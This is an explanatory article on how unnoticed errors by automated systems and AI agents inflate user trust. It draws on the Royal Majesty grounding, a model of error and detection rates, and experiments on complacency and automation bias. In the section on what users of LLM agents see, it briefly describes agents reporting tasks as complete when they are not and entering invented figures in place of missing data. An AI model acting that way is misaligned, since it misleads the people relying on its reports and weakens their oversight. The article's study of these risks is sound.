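# How unnoticed AI agent errors inflate user trust over time

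## Trust, checking and errors that leave no trace

People who use an automated system rarely know how often it fails. They judge by the failures they notice, so a system with hidden errors can look more reliable than it is. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have long examined this problem in cockpits, on ships' bridges and in control rooms. AI agents now raise the same problem, because they carry out long tasks on their own and then report that the work is done.

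### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the night of June 10, 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal about 10 nautical miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Its officers thought the ship was in the shipping lanes, about 17 miles away. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

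The ship steered by GPS. About 52 minutes out of port, the antenna cable came loose from its connector, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. Dead reckoning does not account for wind or current, so the autopilot did not correct for an east-northeasterly wind that steadily pushed the ship toward the west-southwest.

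The receiver marked the change by chirping for one second and displaying the letters SOL and DR, which stayed on its small screen. It also flagged its data as invalid, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that flag, so the map on the main console kept showing the ship within 200 meters of its planned track. The autopilot had its own alarm for bad position data, which compared the GPS position with a dead-reckoning position that the autopilot calculated itself. Once the GPS receiver was dead-reckoning too, from the same speed and heading sensors, the two positions agreed almost exactly, so the alarm never sounded.

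The NTSB found that the error went undetected for more than 34 hours, nearly the whole voyage. During that time the officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the captain required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS. Loran-C, an independent radio navigation system, showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. Two of the three watch officers testified that they had occasionally compared it with the GPS, but the NTSB concluded that nobody was doing so deliberately.

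The GPS had worked well for 3½ years, which may help explain why the officers did not look harder. The NTSB thought they may have come to see a second source of position as unnecessary. When the signal dropped out, as it did from time to time, the map jumped about and the alarm usually went off. In February 1995 the cruise line moved the antenna to reduce these dropouts, and the crew complained much less afterward. By June, in the officers' experience, the GPS seldom failed and its failures were obvious.

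### Trust, reliance, checking and calibration

Trust here means a user's expectation that the system will do the task correctly. Researchers usually measure it by asking users for a rating. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See, defines trust more broadly, as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the user does with the system's output, such as accepting it without change. In Lee and See's account, beliefs shape attitudes such as trust, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions shape behavior such as reliance. Other factors also affect this chain. For example, an operator may trust an automated controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on.

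People also rely on things they do not trust. Some developers evidently doubt AI-generated code and still commit it unchecked, meaning they add it to the project's recorded code. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 report on the state of code. It found that 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code, while only 48% always verified it before committing it. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least 48% neither fully trust the code nor always check it. The gap is less dramatic than it sounds, because this group may include developers who have only slight doubts and rarely skip a check. Sonar also has a commercial interest in the result.

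Studies that measure trust and reliance in the same people find that the two are only loosely related. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed such work and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. A newer experiment, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), found a moderate correlation of 0.425 between participants' scores on a trust questionnaire and their tendency to follow an AI's recommendation, which accounts for about 18% of the variation. A rise in trust ratings is therefore weak evidence about reliance, and researchers who want to know whether people have stopped checking need to observe their checking directly.

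Checking means any action by which the user seeks evidence about the output beyond the system's own account of it. This excludes many actions that look diligent, such as the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty, which reproduced any error in the GPS. Reading the position off the Loran-C would have been a check. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 pairs of a chat assistant's answer and the user's next message. They count "Are you sure?" as checking, but point out that it can send the user back to the system that made the claim. Under the stricter definition used here, the question is a check only if the reply contains something the user can inspect.

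Calibration is the match between a user's trust and the system's reliability. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds what the system can do, and distrust when trust falls short. Calibration can fail even if the user's trust stays the same. The Royal Majesty's GPS was accurate to within 100 meters while its antenna was connected. Confidence in it was well founded when the ship left port at noon but badly misplaced by half past one.

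### Complacency, omission and commission

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) report in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that most definitions share three elements: a person monitors an automated system, monitors it less often than some norm requires, and performance suffers as a result. Some researchers object to the third element because it makes complacency detectable only after something has gone wrong. The definition used here leaves that element out.

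Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that someone who seldom checks a system that almost never fails may be spending their attention sensibly. A fall in checking therefore cannot count as complacency until somebody has established how often the system fails, because the right amount of checking depends on that rate. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in both novices and experts when other tasks competed for their attention, and found that simple practice did not cure it, so inexperience does not explain it.

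People who rely on a flawed aid can make two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the system gave no alert, though Merritt and colleagues define it as failing to act on an accurate signal. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation. The Royal Majesty's officers made both. They assumed the ship's position was good because the position alarm was silent. The depth alarm was silent too, because somebody had left it at the harbor setting of 0 meters instead of the usual 3. At 3 meters, it might have warned them as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. The commission error came earlier that evening, when the chief officer saw a radar target about where the map placed the buoy at the entrance to the Boston lanes and accepted it as that buoy without ever seeing the buoy itself. The target was probably a different buoy, marking a wreck about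 17 miles to the west.

### What the user of an LLM agent sees

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. A chat assistant uses one to answer messages. An LLM agent connects the model to tools and runs it in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as opening a file, running a command or searching the web. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model then chooses the next action. The loop ends when the model stops and writes a message about what it has done. Software developers have adopted agents quickly. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), a summary of the programming site's annual poll, 66% of AI users work with coding agents.

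The closing message is often most of what the user sees. A long task can involve hundreds of actions, and a full log, if the product offers one, is tedious and technical. Reading it would take much of the time the user hoped to save by delegating, so the user reads the closing message instead, perhaps glances at the result, and moves on. But the message comes from the same model that did the work, so a user who relies on it alone is in much the same position as the officers with their hourly plots. The model can also report a task as complete when it is not, an error known as false success.

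The problem is milder with chat assistants. Biswas and Lin found that 31.9% of the answers they examined for checkable claims or recommendations invoked research, experts or another outside authority, while 1.33% contained a written web address. But the reader of a chat answer can see the whole product on the screen, whereas an agent's report describes work stored elsewhere, such as in a codebase, a spreadsheet or a folder of sent emails.

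In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents said they trust AI output when they can easily verify it, while only 7% said they trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions. Long agent runs make easy verification harder, since the work most worth delegating often takes the longest to verify.

### Three ways an error stays unseen

A visible error is a wrong result with a signal the user can see, such as a failed test, while a silent error has no signal that anything failed. The detection rate is the share of a system's errors that the user notices, and silence is only one factor that lowers it.

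In the simplest case, nothing signals the error. The Royal Majesty's main console looked the same after the switch from satellite positions to dead reckoning, so an officer could not have detected the switch by watching the display. An agent creates the same problem if it cannot find a sales figure and enters a plausible number in the spreadsheet instead.

In other cases, a signal exists but nobody looks at it. The letters SOL and DR were displayed on the GPS receiver in the chart room, behind the console. The officers read coordinates off that screen for their plots and knew what the letters meant, but every one of them testified that he had not seen them. Meanwhile, a logging device on the rear wall of the bridge was recording courses that alternated between 197° and 000°, although the ship was holding steady at about 336°. Parasuraman and Riley, in an analysis of how people use and misuse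 automation, list the salience of a system's status indicators among the factors that affect monitoring. An AI agent's user can similarly miss an error message that is deep in a log they never open.

People can also look at the evidence and fail to understand it. Lookouts told the second officer about a yellow light, then several high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. He acknowledged each report and did nothing. The red lights were on Nantucket, too far away to be normally visible from the shipping lanes. He had also failed to find the next buoy in the lanes, but he told the captain he had seen it, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track." A programmer makes a similar but less noticeable mistake when they read through an agent's changes and don't realize that one of them removes a safeguard.

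The boundaries between these cases depend on where the user is, since the same GPS failure gave no sign at the console but was visible in the chart room. The distinction still matters because each case needs a different fix, and the NTSB asked for all of them. It wanted navigation systems to compare independent position receivers and warn of any discrepancy, which creates a signal where there was none. It wanted critical alarms to keep sounding until somebody turns them off, which makes an existing signal hard to miss. It also wanted formal training, so that officers could recognize a malfunction when the evidence was in front of them.

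### The strong and the weak form of the claim

The claim that unseen errors inflate trust has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, unseen errors raise trust, because the user mistakes failed tasks for successes and trusts the system more after each one. In the weak form, unseen errors only keep trust from falling. The trust may come from real successes, the system's reputation or a generous first impression, and the user never notices the errors that would have lowered it.

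The strong and weak forms are easy to confuse because both leave the user trusting too much, but they require different evidence. To support the strong form, a researcher has to measure trust repeatedly while the system makes errors that the researcher knows about and the user does not, and find that trust rises. Even then, the system's successes could explain the rise. If an agent completes nine tasks out of ten, those nine give the user good reason to trust it more, and the researcher must show that the tenth, a failure the user mistook for a success, increased trust further. The weak form, which is better supported, needs only a comparison between users who missed the errors and similar users who saw them.

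The Royal Majesty is a case of the weak form. The officers had good reason to trust the GPS after years of mostly accurate service, and because it failed silently, they had no reason to stop. Their confidence may also have grown during the voyage, as hourly fixes kept landing on the planned track, but nobody was measuring it. The testimony that the NTSB collected afterward shows that the officers saw no need to doubt the GPS, but nothing in it indicates that they trusted it more on the second day than on the first.

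## How users estimate reliability from the failures they see

A simple model can show how much unnoticed errors might inflate a user's estimate of an agent's reliability, and what the user has to assume for this to happen. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

### A model with two rates

Let e be the agent's true error rate, the share of tasks it gets wrong, and let d be the detection rate, the share of those errors the user notices. The user sees failures at a rate of e × d. For example, if an agent does 100 tasks with an error rate of 10% and a detection rate of 20%, on average it makes ten errors and the user notices two. The other 98 tasks look fine to the user.

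The user needs a starting belief to turn this count into an estimate of reliability. A neutral choice is the uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the first task. With this prior, the average estimate is the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of tasks plus two. A user who counts 98 successes in 100 tasks estimates reliability at 99/102, or about 97%, when the agent's true reliability is 90%. If the user had seen all ten errors, the estimate would have been 91/102, or about 89%.

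More experience does not correct the estimate. As the number of tasks grows, the estimate settles at 1 − e × d, which is 98% here, and the user becomes more certain of it. After only 100 tasks, this user would put the chance that the agent's reliability is 90% or lower at about 0.2%.

The gap between apparent and true reliability settles at e × (1 − d), the rate of missed errors, where e is the agent's error rate and d is the share of its errors that the user notices. The user cannot separate e from d by counting the failures they see. If an agent errs on 10% of tasks and the user notices 20% of its errors, it shows the same 2% failure rate as an agent that errs on 2% of tasks and whose errors are all noticed. Missed errors can even reverse a comparison. If a third agent errs on 5% of tasks and the user notices 80% of its errors, the user sees a 4% failure rate and would prefer the first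 agent, which errs twice as often. A new version of an agent could likewise seem better only because its errors had become harder to spot.

### The loop between trust and checking

The user partly controls the detection rate, d = c × h, where c is the chance that the user checks a task and h is the chance that a check finds an error if there is one. Suppose the agent gets 10% of tasks wrong and h is 0.5. A new user who checks 80% of tasks notices 40% of the errors and sees the agent fail on 4% of tasks. If the user later checks only 30%, they notice 15% of the errors and see a failure rate of 1.5%. The agent seems to have improved a lot, although its error rate is still 10%.

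If the apparent improvement leads the user to check even less, they see fewer failures and the agent seems more reliable still. Suppose that after each batch of tasks, a user sets the share they check next to 15 times the failure rate they just saw, capped at 100%. This policy is fairly cautious, since a user who knew the true error rate of 10% would check everything. But a user who starts by checking 80% of tasks sees a 4% failure rate and cuts back to 60%. They then see 3% and cut back to 45%, then see 2.25% and cut back to about 34%. The share they check keeps falling by a quarter each round, and the agent's apparent reliability climbs toward 100%.

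Checking can also increase over time. With these numbers, it falls whenever the multiplier is below 20, but above 20 each failure found prompts enough extra checks to find more failures, until the user checks everything. Users who remember earlier batches, instead of judging by the latest one, will adjust their checking more slowly.

Errors that surface without a check, as when a program crashes or a client complains, can stop the decline in checking. If one error in ten surfaces this way, checking in the example levels off at about 46% of tasks. The user still sees a failure rate of only about 3%, less than a third of the true rate. Harder tasks can have a similar effect because they raise the agent's true error rate, so more failures come to light. A user can also keep d from falling by checking a fixed share of tasks however well the agent seems to be doing, though this doesn't help with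 errors that the checks miss.

Users can also correct for checking less often by counting failures per check instead of per task. In 100 tasks, 80 checks find four errors on average and 30 checks find 1.5. Both are 5% of checks, so the agent no longer seems to improve. This works only if the checked tasks are about as error-prone as the rest. Even then, 5% is half the true error rate, because checks miss half the errors.

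In *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a similar drift in people who learn the outcome of only some of their decisions. One example is a police officer who searches anyone who seems suspicious enough and never learns whether the people they let go were guilty. Each search of an innocent person makes the officer more reluctant to search. If the officer assumes that everyone they let go was innocent, they get no reason to become less reluctant, so they search fewer and fewer people. A user who checks an agent's work is in much the same position, since each check that finds nothing discourages further checking, and the errors they miss give them no reason to check more. The drift reversed when the simulated decision makers instead assumed they had been wrong every time they got no feedback, so the result depends on what people assume about the outcomes they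 never see.

### How people fill in missing outcomes

In the model, trust inflates only if the user treats "no failure seen" as "no failure". A user who knew that they noticed only 20% of errors would divide the two failures they saw by 0.2 and get ten, the true number. This estimate is noisy, since seeing one more failure would raise it from ten to 15, but it is not biased toward trust. However, users rarely know their detection rate, and they cannot work it out from a record that omits the errors they missed. Planting known faults is one way to measure it. Without knowing that rate, a user who raises no false alarms can still treat the failure rate they see as a minimum.

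Economists use the term "selection neglect" for the failure to make this kind of correction, and have tested for it in the laboratory. López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, gave each participant a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls and asked whether 10, 40 or 60 were red. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls and displayed every red one but only 10% of the blue ones, so the blue balls were like errors that are detected 10% of the time.

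The 62 participants who knew the exact rule guessed 60 red balls 31% of the time, close to the one-third of cases in which that guess was expected to be right. Another 62 who knew only that the computer was hiding some draws guessed 60 in 53% of cases, and those who heard nothing about hidden draws did so in 57%. All three groups grew more confident over the ten rounds, even though many participants were seeing samples far too red to be random. Participants who scored as more reflective were no better protected and, if anything, stuck more consistently to the mistaken assumption that they were seeing a fair sample.

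In this experiment the hidden balls are missing, whereas an agent's hidden errors look like successes. The difference barely matters if the agent is fairly reliable. Leaving out the eight missed errors in the 100-task example, instead of counting them as successes, gives two failures in 92 tasks, or 2.2% instead of 2%. It matters more which group of participants an agent's users resemble. Most users presumably know that they miss some errors but not how many, much like the participants who got a vague warning and hardly benefited from it.

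Even people who know how their evidence was selected do not always correct for what is missing. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) reports an experiment in which participants estimated the average of six numbers after seeing only some of them. They knew that the computer tended to withhold numbers that contradicted their first guess. Many participants ignored the withheld numbers altogether, while others corrected for them fully. Neglect was more common when the calculation was more complex, even when the missing numbers were no harder to infer. An on-screen reminder cut neglect by about half, which suggests that many people could have made the correction but did not think of it. Users who are busy with other work may likewise not think to correct for agent errors they haven't seen.

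People learn about agents from colleagues as well as from their own use, and what they hear from colleagues is selective too. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game where participants could learn from other people's outcomes.

However, *Constructivist Coding*, a 2007 experiment, found that learning from selective feedback did not impair people's performance. The participants seemed to reconstruct the missing outcomes from what they knew about the task. If users do the same with agents, someone who thinks that agents often fail quietly will assume that some of the unchecked work is wrong, while someone who already trusts the agent will assume the unchecked work is right and trust the agent more. None of these experiments involved an AI agent, so they show that people can make the mistake, but not how often users of agents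 do.

### How trust moves after each success and failure

Unlike the user in the model, real people do not give every outcome the same weight. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, asked 75 people to rate their trust in an automated aid from 0 to 100 after each of 40 decisions. The participants first viewed 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each trial they saw two pictures, picked the one they remembered, read the aid's suggestion and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was correct before rating their trust. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Participants knew it was imperfect but not exactly how reliable it was.

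| Participant's first choice | Aid's suggestion | Final choice | Average change in trust (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

In trials that were otherwise alike, a wrong suggestion lowered trust in the aid roughly three times as much as a correct one raised it. Yang and colleagues also found outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. Participants who had been right at first lowered their trust by 5.0 points when they followed a wrong suggestion, but by only 3.7 points when they ignored it and got the answer right, although the aid was equally wrong both times. There was no clear outcome bias after correct suggestions.

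The results also show a contrast effect, in which people judge the aid partly by comparison with themselves. A correct suggestion raised trust by 1.9 points if the participant had been wrong at first, compared with 1.2 points if they had been right. A wrong suggestion lowered trust more if the participant had been right at first, but this effect was weaker and only marginally significant.

By the last trial, average trust was about 57 points in the group whose aid was 70% reliable, 74 in the 80% group and 82 in the 90% group. The size of individual trust adjustments did not differ significantly between the groups. The more reliable aids seem to have ended up with more trust because participants saw them fail less often, as in the e × d model.

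In this experiment, however, d was effectively 100%. There were only two pictures to choose from, so anyone who knew whether their final choice was correct also knew whether the aid had been right. When participants remembered the correct picture but switched because of a wrong suggestion, this feedback led them to lower their trust by 5.0 points on average. Without it, they might have believed that the aid had saved them from a mistake, and in the trials where the aid really did so, trust rose by 1.9 points. One hidden error could therefore make a difference of almost seven points. Yang and colleagues did not run trials without feedback, so this is only an estimate, and it is probably near the upper end of what is plausible because many participants might have stayed unsure whether the aid was right.

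Outcome bias may affect how users judge even the errors they catch. A user who fixes an agent's mistake before it does harm may forgive it too easily, so checking could correct the work and still leave trust higher than it should be.

### Bayesian models of trust

Several researchers have built models that predict a person's trust from a machine's track record. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) represents trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution, α/(α + β). Each success adds a fixed weight, ws, to α, and each failure adds another weight, wf, to β. The 100-task example is a special case in which α and β start at 1 and both weights equal 1.

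Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones that flagged possible threats. Over 100 trials, its typical error was about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two earlier models. Failures generally affected trust more than successes did (wf was larger than ws), as Yang and colleagues also found. The model did not suit some participants whose trust swung widely, or four who almost always reported very low trust. A later study, *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024), also sorted its participants into three types, so a single rule for updating trust probably does not describe all users.

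If the machine's reliability, r, stays constant, trust in this model settles at r × ws / (r × ws + (1 − r) × wf). In one illustration, Guo and Yang use weights of 20 for a success (ws) and 50 for a failure (wf). At a true reliability of 90%, trust then settles at about 78%, so a user who sees every failure trusts the machine too little. If the user notices only 20% of the errors, the apparent reliability of 98% replaces r, and trust settles at about 95%. Giving failures extra weight therefore protects people from overtrust only while they can see the failures. In this example, the extra weight and the missed errors cancel out when the user notices about 43% of the errors.

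Guo and Yang's model uses the machine's actual successes and failures, so using apparent reliability instead changes the model. They restrict it to situations where the person can observe the machine's performance, and they list the assumption that results are available immediately as a limitation. In their example, a household robot gives an elderly person an out-of-date reminder about a medical appointment. The person discovers the error at the doctor's office, late but without having to check for it, whereas a user may never discover that an agent has put a wrong figure in a spreadsheet.

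The model also assumes that people's trust in the machine does not affect what they see, but a user who trusts an agent may check less and therefore see fewer failures. Trust then cannot settle at a fixed level until the amount of checking stops changing. The model counts each task as either a success or a failure, whereas a long report can be mostly right and contain one serious mistake. It also assumes constant reliability, so a real improvement in an agent would be hard to tell apart from a drop in checking.

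In the model, trust becomes harder to shift as experience accumulates. With equal weights, a failure after ten apparently clean tasks cuts the estimate from about 92% to 85%. One more visible failure after the 100 tasks in the example cuts it only from about 97% to 96%. A user who has counted many hidden errors as successes may therefore lose little trust after a failure that should worry them. But they might also react more sharply than the model predicts. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) modeled people's trust in a robot that cleared a table, and the people who trusted the robot most appeared to lose the most trust when it failed.

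Inflated trust could also spread to other tasks. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) showed 32 people a household robot and a simulated self-driving car, each of which either succeeded or failed at two tasks. What participants saw changed their trust in the machine's ability to do other tasks, especially similar ones. The failures were obvious, such as a car stopping short of its parking spot. If trust spreads the same way when failures are hidden, an agent's apparent success with simple spreadsheets could raise users' trust in its financial forecasts.

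In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) simulate an operator who repeatedly chooses between automatic and manual control. When the operator can observe how capable the automation is, their belief about it moves toward the truth. When they cannot, it drifts back toward their initial belief. With some kinds of automation, the operator learns about its capability only by using it. Simulated operators who switched such automation off after a fault were slow to switch it back on, because they could not see that it had recovered. With LLM agents, trust rather than distrust may keep users from seeing evidence of capability, since a user can accept an agent's work for months without learning whether it was right.

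Gao and Lee's rule makes a different prediction from the e × d model about unchecked work. Under their rule, a user who lost trust in an agent after a bad failure would gradually regain it just by not checking, but their trust would not rise above its starting point. That fits the weak form of the claim that unseen errors inflate trust. The strong form requires users to count each unchecked task as a success. Gao and Lee's model accounted for 74% to 79% of the variance in the behavior of 24 people who ran a simulated juice pasteurization plant. But the participants could always observe how the automation was performing, so the data cannot show which form is closer to the truth when that information is missing.

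## What experiments with automated aids found

Long before LLM agents existed, psychologists tested whether people check an automated aid less the longer it seems to work. In a typical experiment, volunteers run a simulated cockpit or control room with an aid that is usually right, and the researchers record what happens when it is wrong.

### Missing the failures of an automated monitor

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants kept a target centered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automated routine monitored the gauges for malfunctions. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, it switched between the two levels every 10 minutes. After about 20 minutes,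 people with the constant routine were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than people whose routine switched.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives more detail on what appears to be the main experiment, which had 24 participants. Four gauges each had a pointer that normally hovered around the middle of its scale, and 16 times in every 10-minute block a malfunction pushed one of the pointers off center. If the routine caught the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer fixed the fault in four seconds. If the routine missed it, the error was silent. A green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key. A fault that nobody noticed corrected itself after 10 seconds, which removed the evidence of the routine's error.

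The routine caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions at its high level and nine at its low level. The alternating routine switched between these two levels, so both groups had an average of about 4.5 misses to find per block. The two groups had been equally good at monitoring the gauges by hand, but the alternating group was soon finding more than 80% of the misses, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. The researchers attribute this to people settling early on a fixed view of a system that never changes and no longer looking for evidence against it.

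Within the constant group, whether the routine missed two or seven malfunctions per 10-minute block made no significant difference. Participants could learn only from the misses they noticed, so the extra misses may not have warned them. The subgroups were also small, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the routine off, so it caught none of the malfunctions. The constant group then improved but did not catch up with the alternating group.

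This effect seems to require competing work. When monitoring was the only task, Parasuraman and colleagues found that people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. People could still notice the routine's misses, but having the routine gave them a reason, or an excuse, to spend their attention elsewhere.

### One early failure

The routine in the flight simulation failed many times an hour, whereas a group at the Berlin Institute of Technology studied the effect of a single failure. For *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey trained 88 engineering students to run the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) evidently reports the same experiment, since the participants, design and statistics all match, and adds another on the same simulator.

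The students spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and had to pass a test before they could take part. They were then given an aid. Whenever a part such as a valve or sensor broke, a red alarm came on and the aid displayed a cause. If the student accepted the diagnosis, the aid carried out the repair. To check the diagnosis first, the student could click on tank levels, flow meters and history graphs, each of which stayed visible for 10 seconds. Meanwhile, the students had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appeared at random. The researchers told them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and to always check a diagnosis before accepting it.

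The four groups of 22 students differed in two ways. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave each student either five correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, followed by a wrong one. All the students expected the session to last two and a half hours, so they couldn't guess when it would end.

The researchers tracked trust on a 10-point scale in the two groups with the longer session. Among students who saw no early failure, trust was already fairly high after the practice trials and rose over the first three half-hour blocks. The wrong diagnosis at the end of the fourth block brought it down to slightly below its starting level. Among students who saw an early failure, trust fell sharply and was still low five correct diagnoses later. It recovered slowly over the next ten but never reached the other group's level, and it dropped again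 after the second failure, though by less.

These reactions are much larger than a simple count of successes and failures would produce. For a user who starts with a neutral belief, one failure after 20 successes would lower the estimate of reliability only from about 95% to 91%. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one, though this figure is rough because the last rating before the second failure came after only 15. Yang and colleagues found a much lower ratio, about three to one, in their picture-memory task, where the aid was wrong much more often. The ratios may differ because failures stand out more when they are rare.

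The early failure also affected behavior. Students who had seen one looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for students who had not. In other words, students without that experience skipped about three times as many of the necessary readings. They were also more likely to make a commission error by accepting the wrong diagnosis at the end:

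| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 (0%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The difference between 20.4% and 4.5% is statistically significant, but it amounts to seven people. The higher figure is also at the low end for this simulator, since between 21% and 75% of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis in earlier studies by the same group. However, one of those studies supports the benefit of an early failure, as people who had experienced failures during training relied on the aid less blindly. This benefit is the main argument for deliberately including failures in training.

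### Trust rose, but checking did not fall

The Berlin researchers expected trust and checking to form a loop much like the one in the previous section, with trust rising and checking falling as the successes added up. Trust did rise over the session among students without an early failure, and students with one regained much of their trust. But the share of necessary readings that students looked at did not change significantly from block to block in either of the longer groups, and students with an early failure went on checking almost everything.

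Commission errors did not increase after a longer run of correct diagnoses either. Of the 44 students who had received 20 correct diagnoses, 5 accepted the wrong one at the end, compared with 6 of the 44 who had received only five. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, those with the longer run made fewer errors (three against six), although the gap is too small to mean much. The difference between 92.0% and 97.4% therefore seems to reflect a lasting effect of one early failure, with little sign that the other group checked less over time.

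In the other experiment in Manzey and colleagues, 42 students worked with one of three versions of the aid. Over three blocks, they looked at fewer of the readings that were relevant to a diagnosis but not necessary for verifying it. They kept looking at about 93.5% of the necessary ones. The researchers regard this as students learning to check efficiently, which seems fair.

How thoroughly students checked the aid's diagnoses depended more on effort than on time. They completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, and 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and watch how it responded. The students who skipped these harder checks most had an aid that also did the repairs, so they never had to work the controls after accepting a diagnosis.

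These results don't rule out a slow decline in checking outside the laboratory. The participants were well-trained students who had just been told to check everything, and the session lasted a few hours at most. Manzey and colleagues point out that in real workplaces such effects usually develop over months and years, and that it is hard to know how compressing them into such a short session changes the result. Still, checking had plenty of room to fall from 92%, and it did not fall during 20 straight successes. The claim that success steadily erodes checking needs evidence from longer periods of use.

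### Looking without noticing

In the 88-person experiment, 11 students accepted the wrong final diagnosis. Six of them had not checked every reading they needed. The other five had, but four of those could not report the readings correctly when the researchers asked after the simulation stopped. Three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had accepted the diagnosis anyway. Of the 77 students who caught the error, four had trouble recalling the readings.

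The pattern was stronger in the 42-person experiment. Eighteen students accepted the aid's first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had looked at all the information they needed to reject it. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of 14 students working without any aid got it right. Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as they had when the aid was correct, while students who rejected it slowed down. This is consistent with the first group checking the readings without much thought, but the others may have slowed down because they had already noticed that the readings conflicted with the diagnosis.

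The Berlin experiments suggest that people who check nearly everything can still be likely to miss an error. A researcher who saw only the record of clicks would have thought 11 of those 18 students were careful users. An inattentive check may also raise trust more than no check, because a user who believes they have verified a result has reason to count it as a success. The experiments did not test that possibility.

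### Which failures cost the most trust

An aid can fail by giving no advice, which is hard to overlook, or by giving wrong advice, which looks like any other advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two in a process-control simulation. Participants got used to an aid that was right several times in a row, and then, without warning, it either disappeared or was wrong. Both failures made people slower and less accurate and added to their workload, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more, presumably because people whose aid disappeared could tell that they now had to find the answer themselves. The aid had performed equally well before both kinds of failure, so the difference came from how the failure looked.

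Trust also depends on whether the user could have done the task alone. In two experiments on target detection, some participants had an aid that made mistakes only on difficult trials, while others had one that made mistakes on easy trials. The second group trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where they most needed help, and their overall performance suffered. Missed targets and false alarms had similar effects. One explanation is that people often cannot tell when an aid gets a difficult trial wrong, so the mistake doesn't reduce their trust. Another is that they notice the mistake but think it excusable, whereas failing at something easy makes the aid look incompetent. If the first explanation is right, users will keep trusting an aid more than they should when it makes mistakes only on tasks they could not do themselves.

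Early mistakes can also outweigh later improvement. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues gave participants an aid for identifying the dominant color in a display and changed its reliability over 300 trials. Trust started high and then declined when reliability fell from 100% to 50%, but it also declined when reliability rose from 50% to 100%. Trust did rise in a group whose aid improved from 70% to 100%, so people can come to trust an improving aid if it does not start out too badly.

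In the same experiments, the aid's reliability affected trust more when participants were more confident in their own ability. This may be because confident people are better at telling when the aid is wrong, or because they are quicker to blame it when it disagrees with them.

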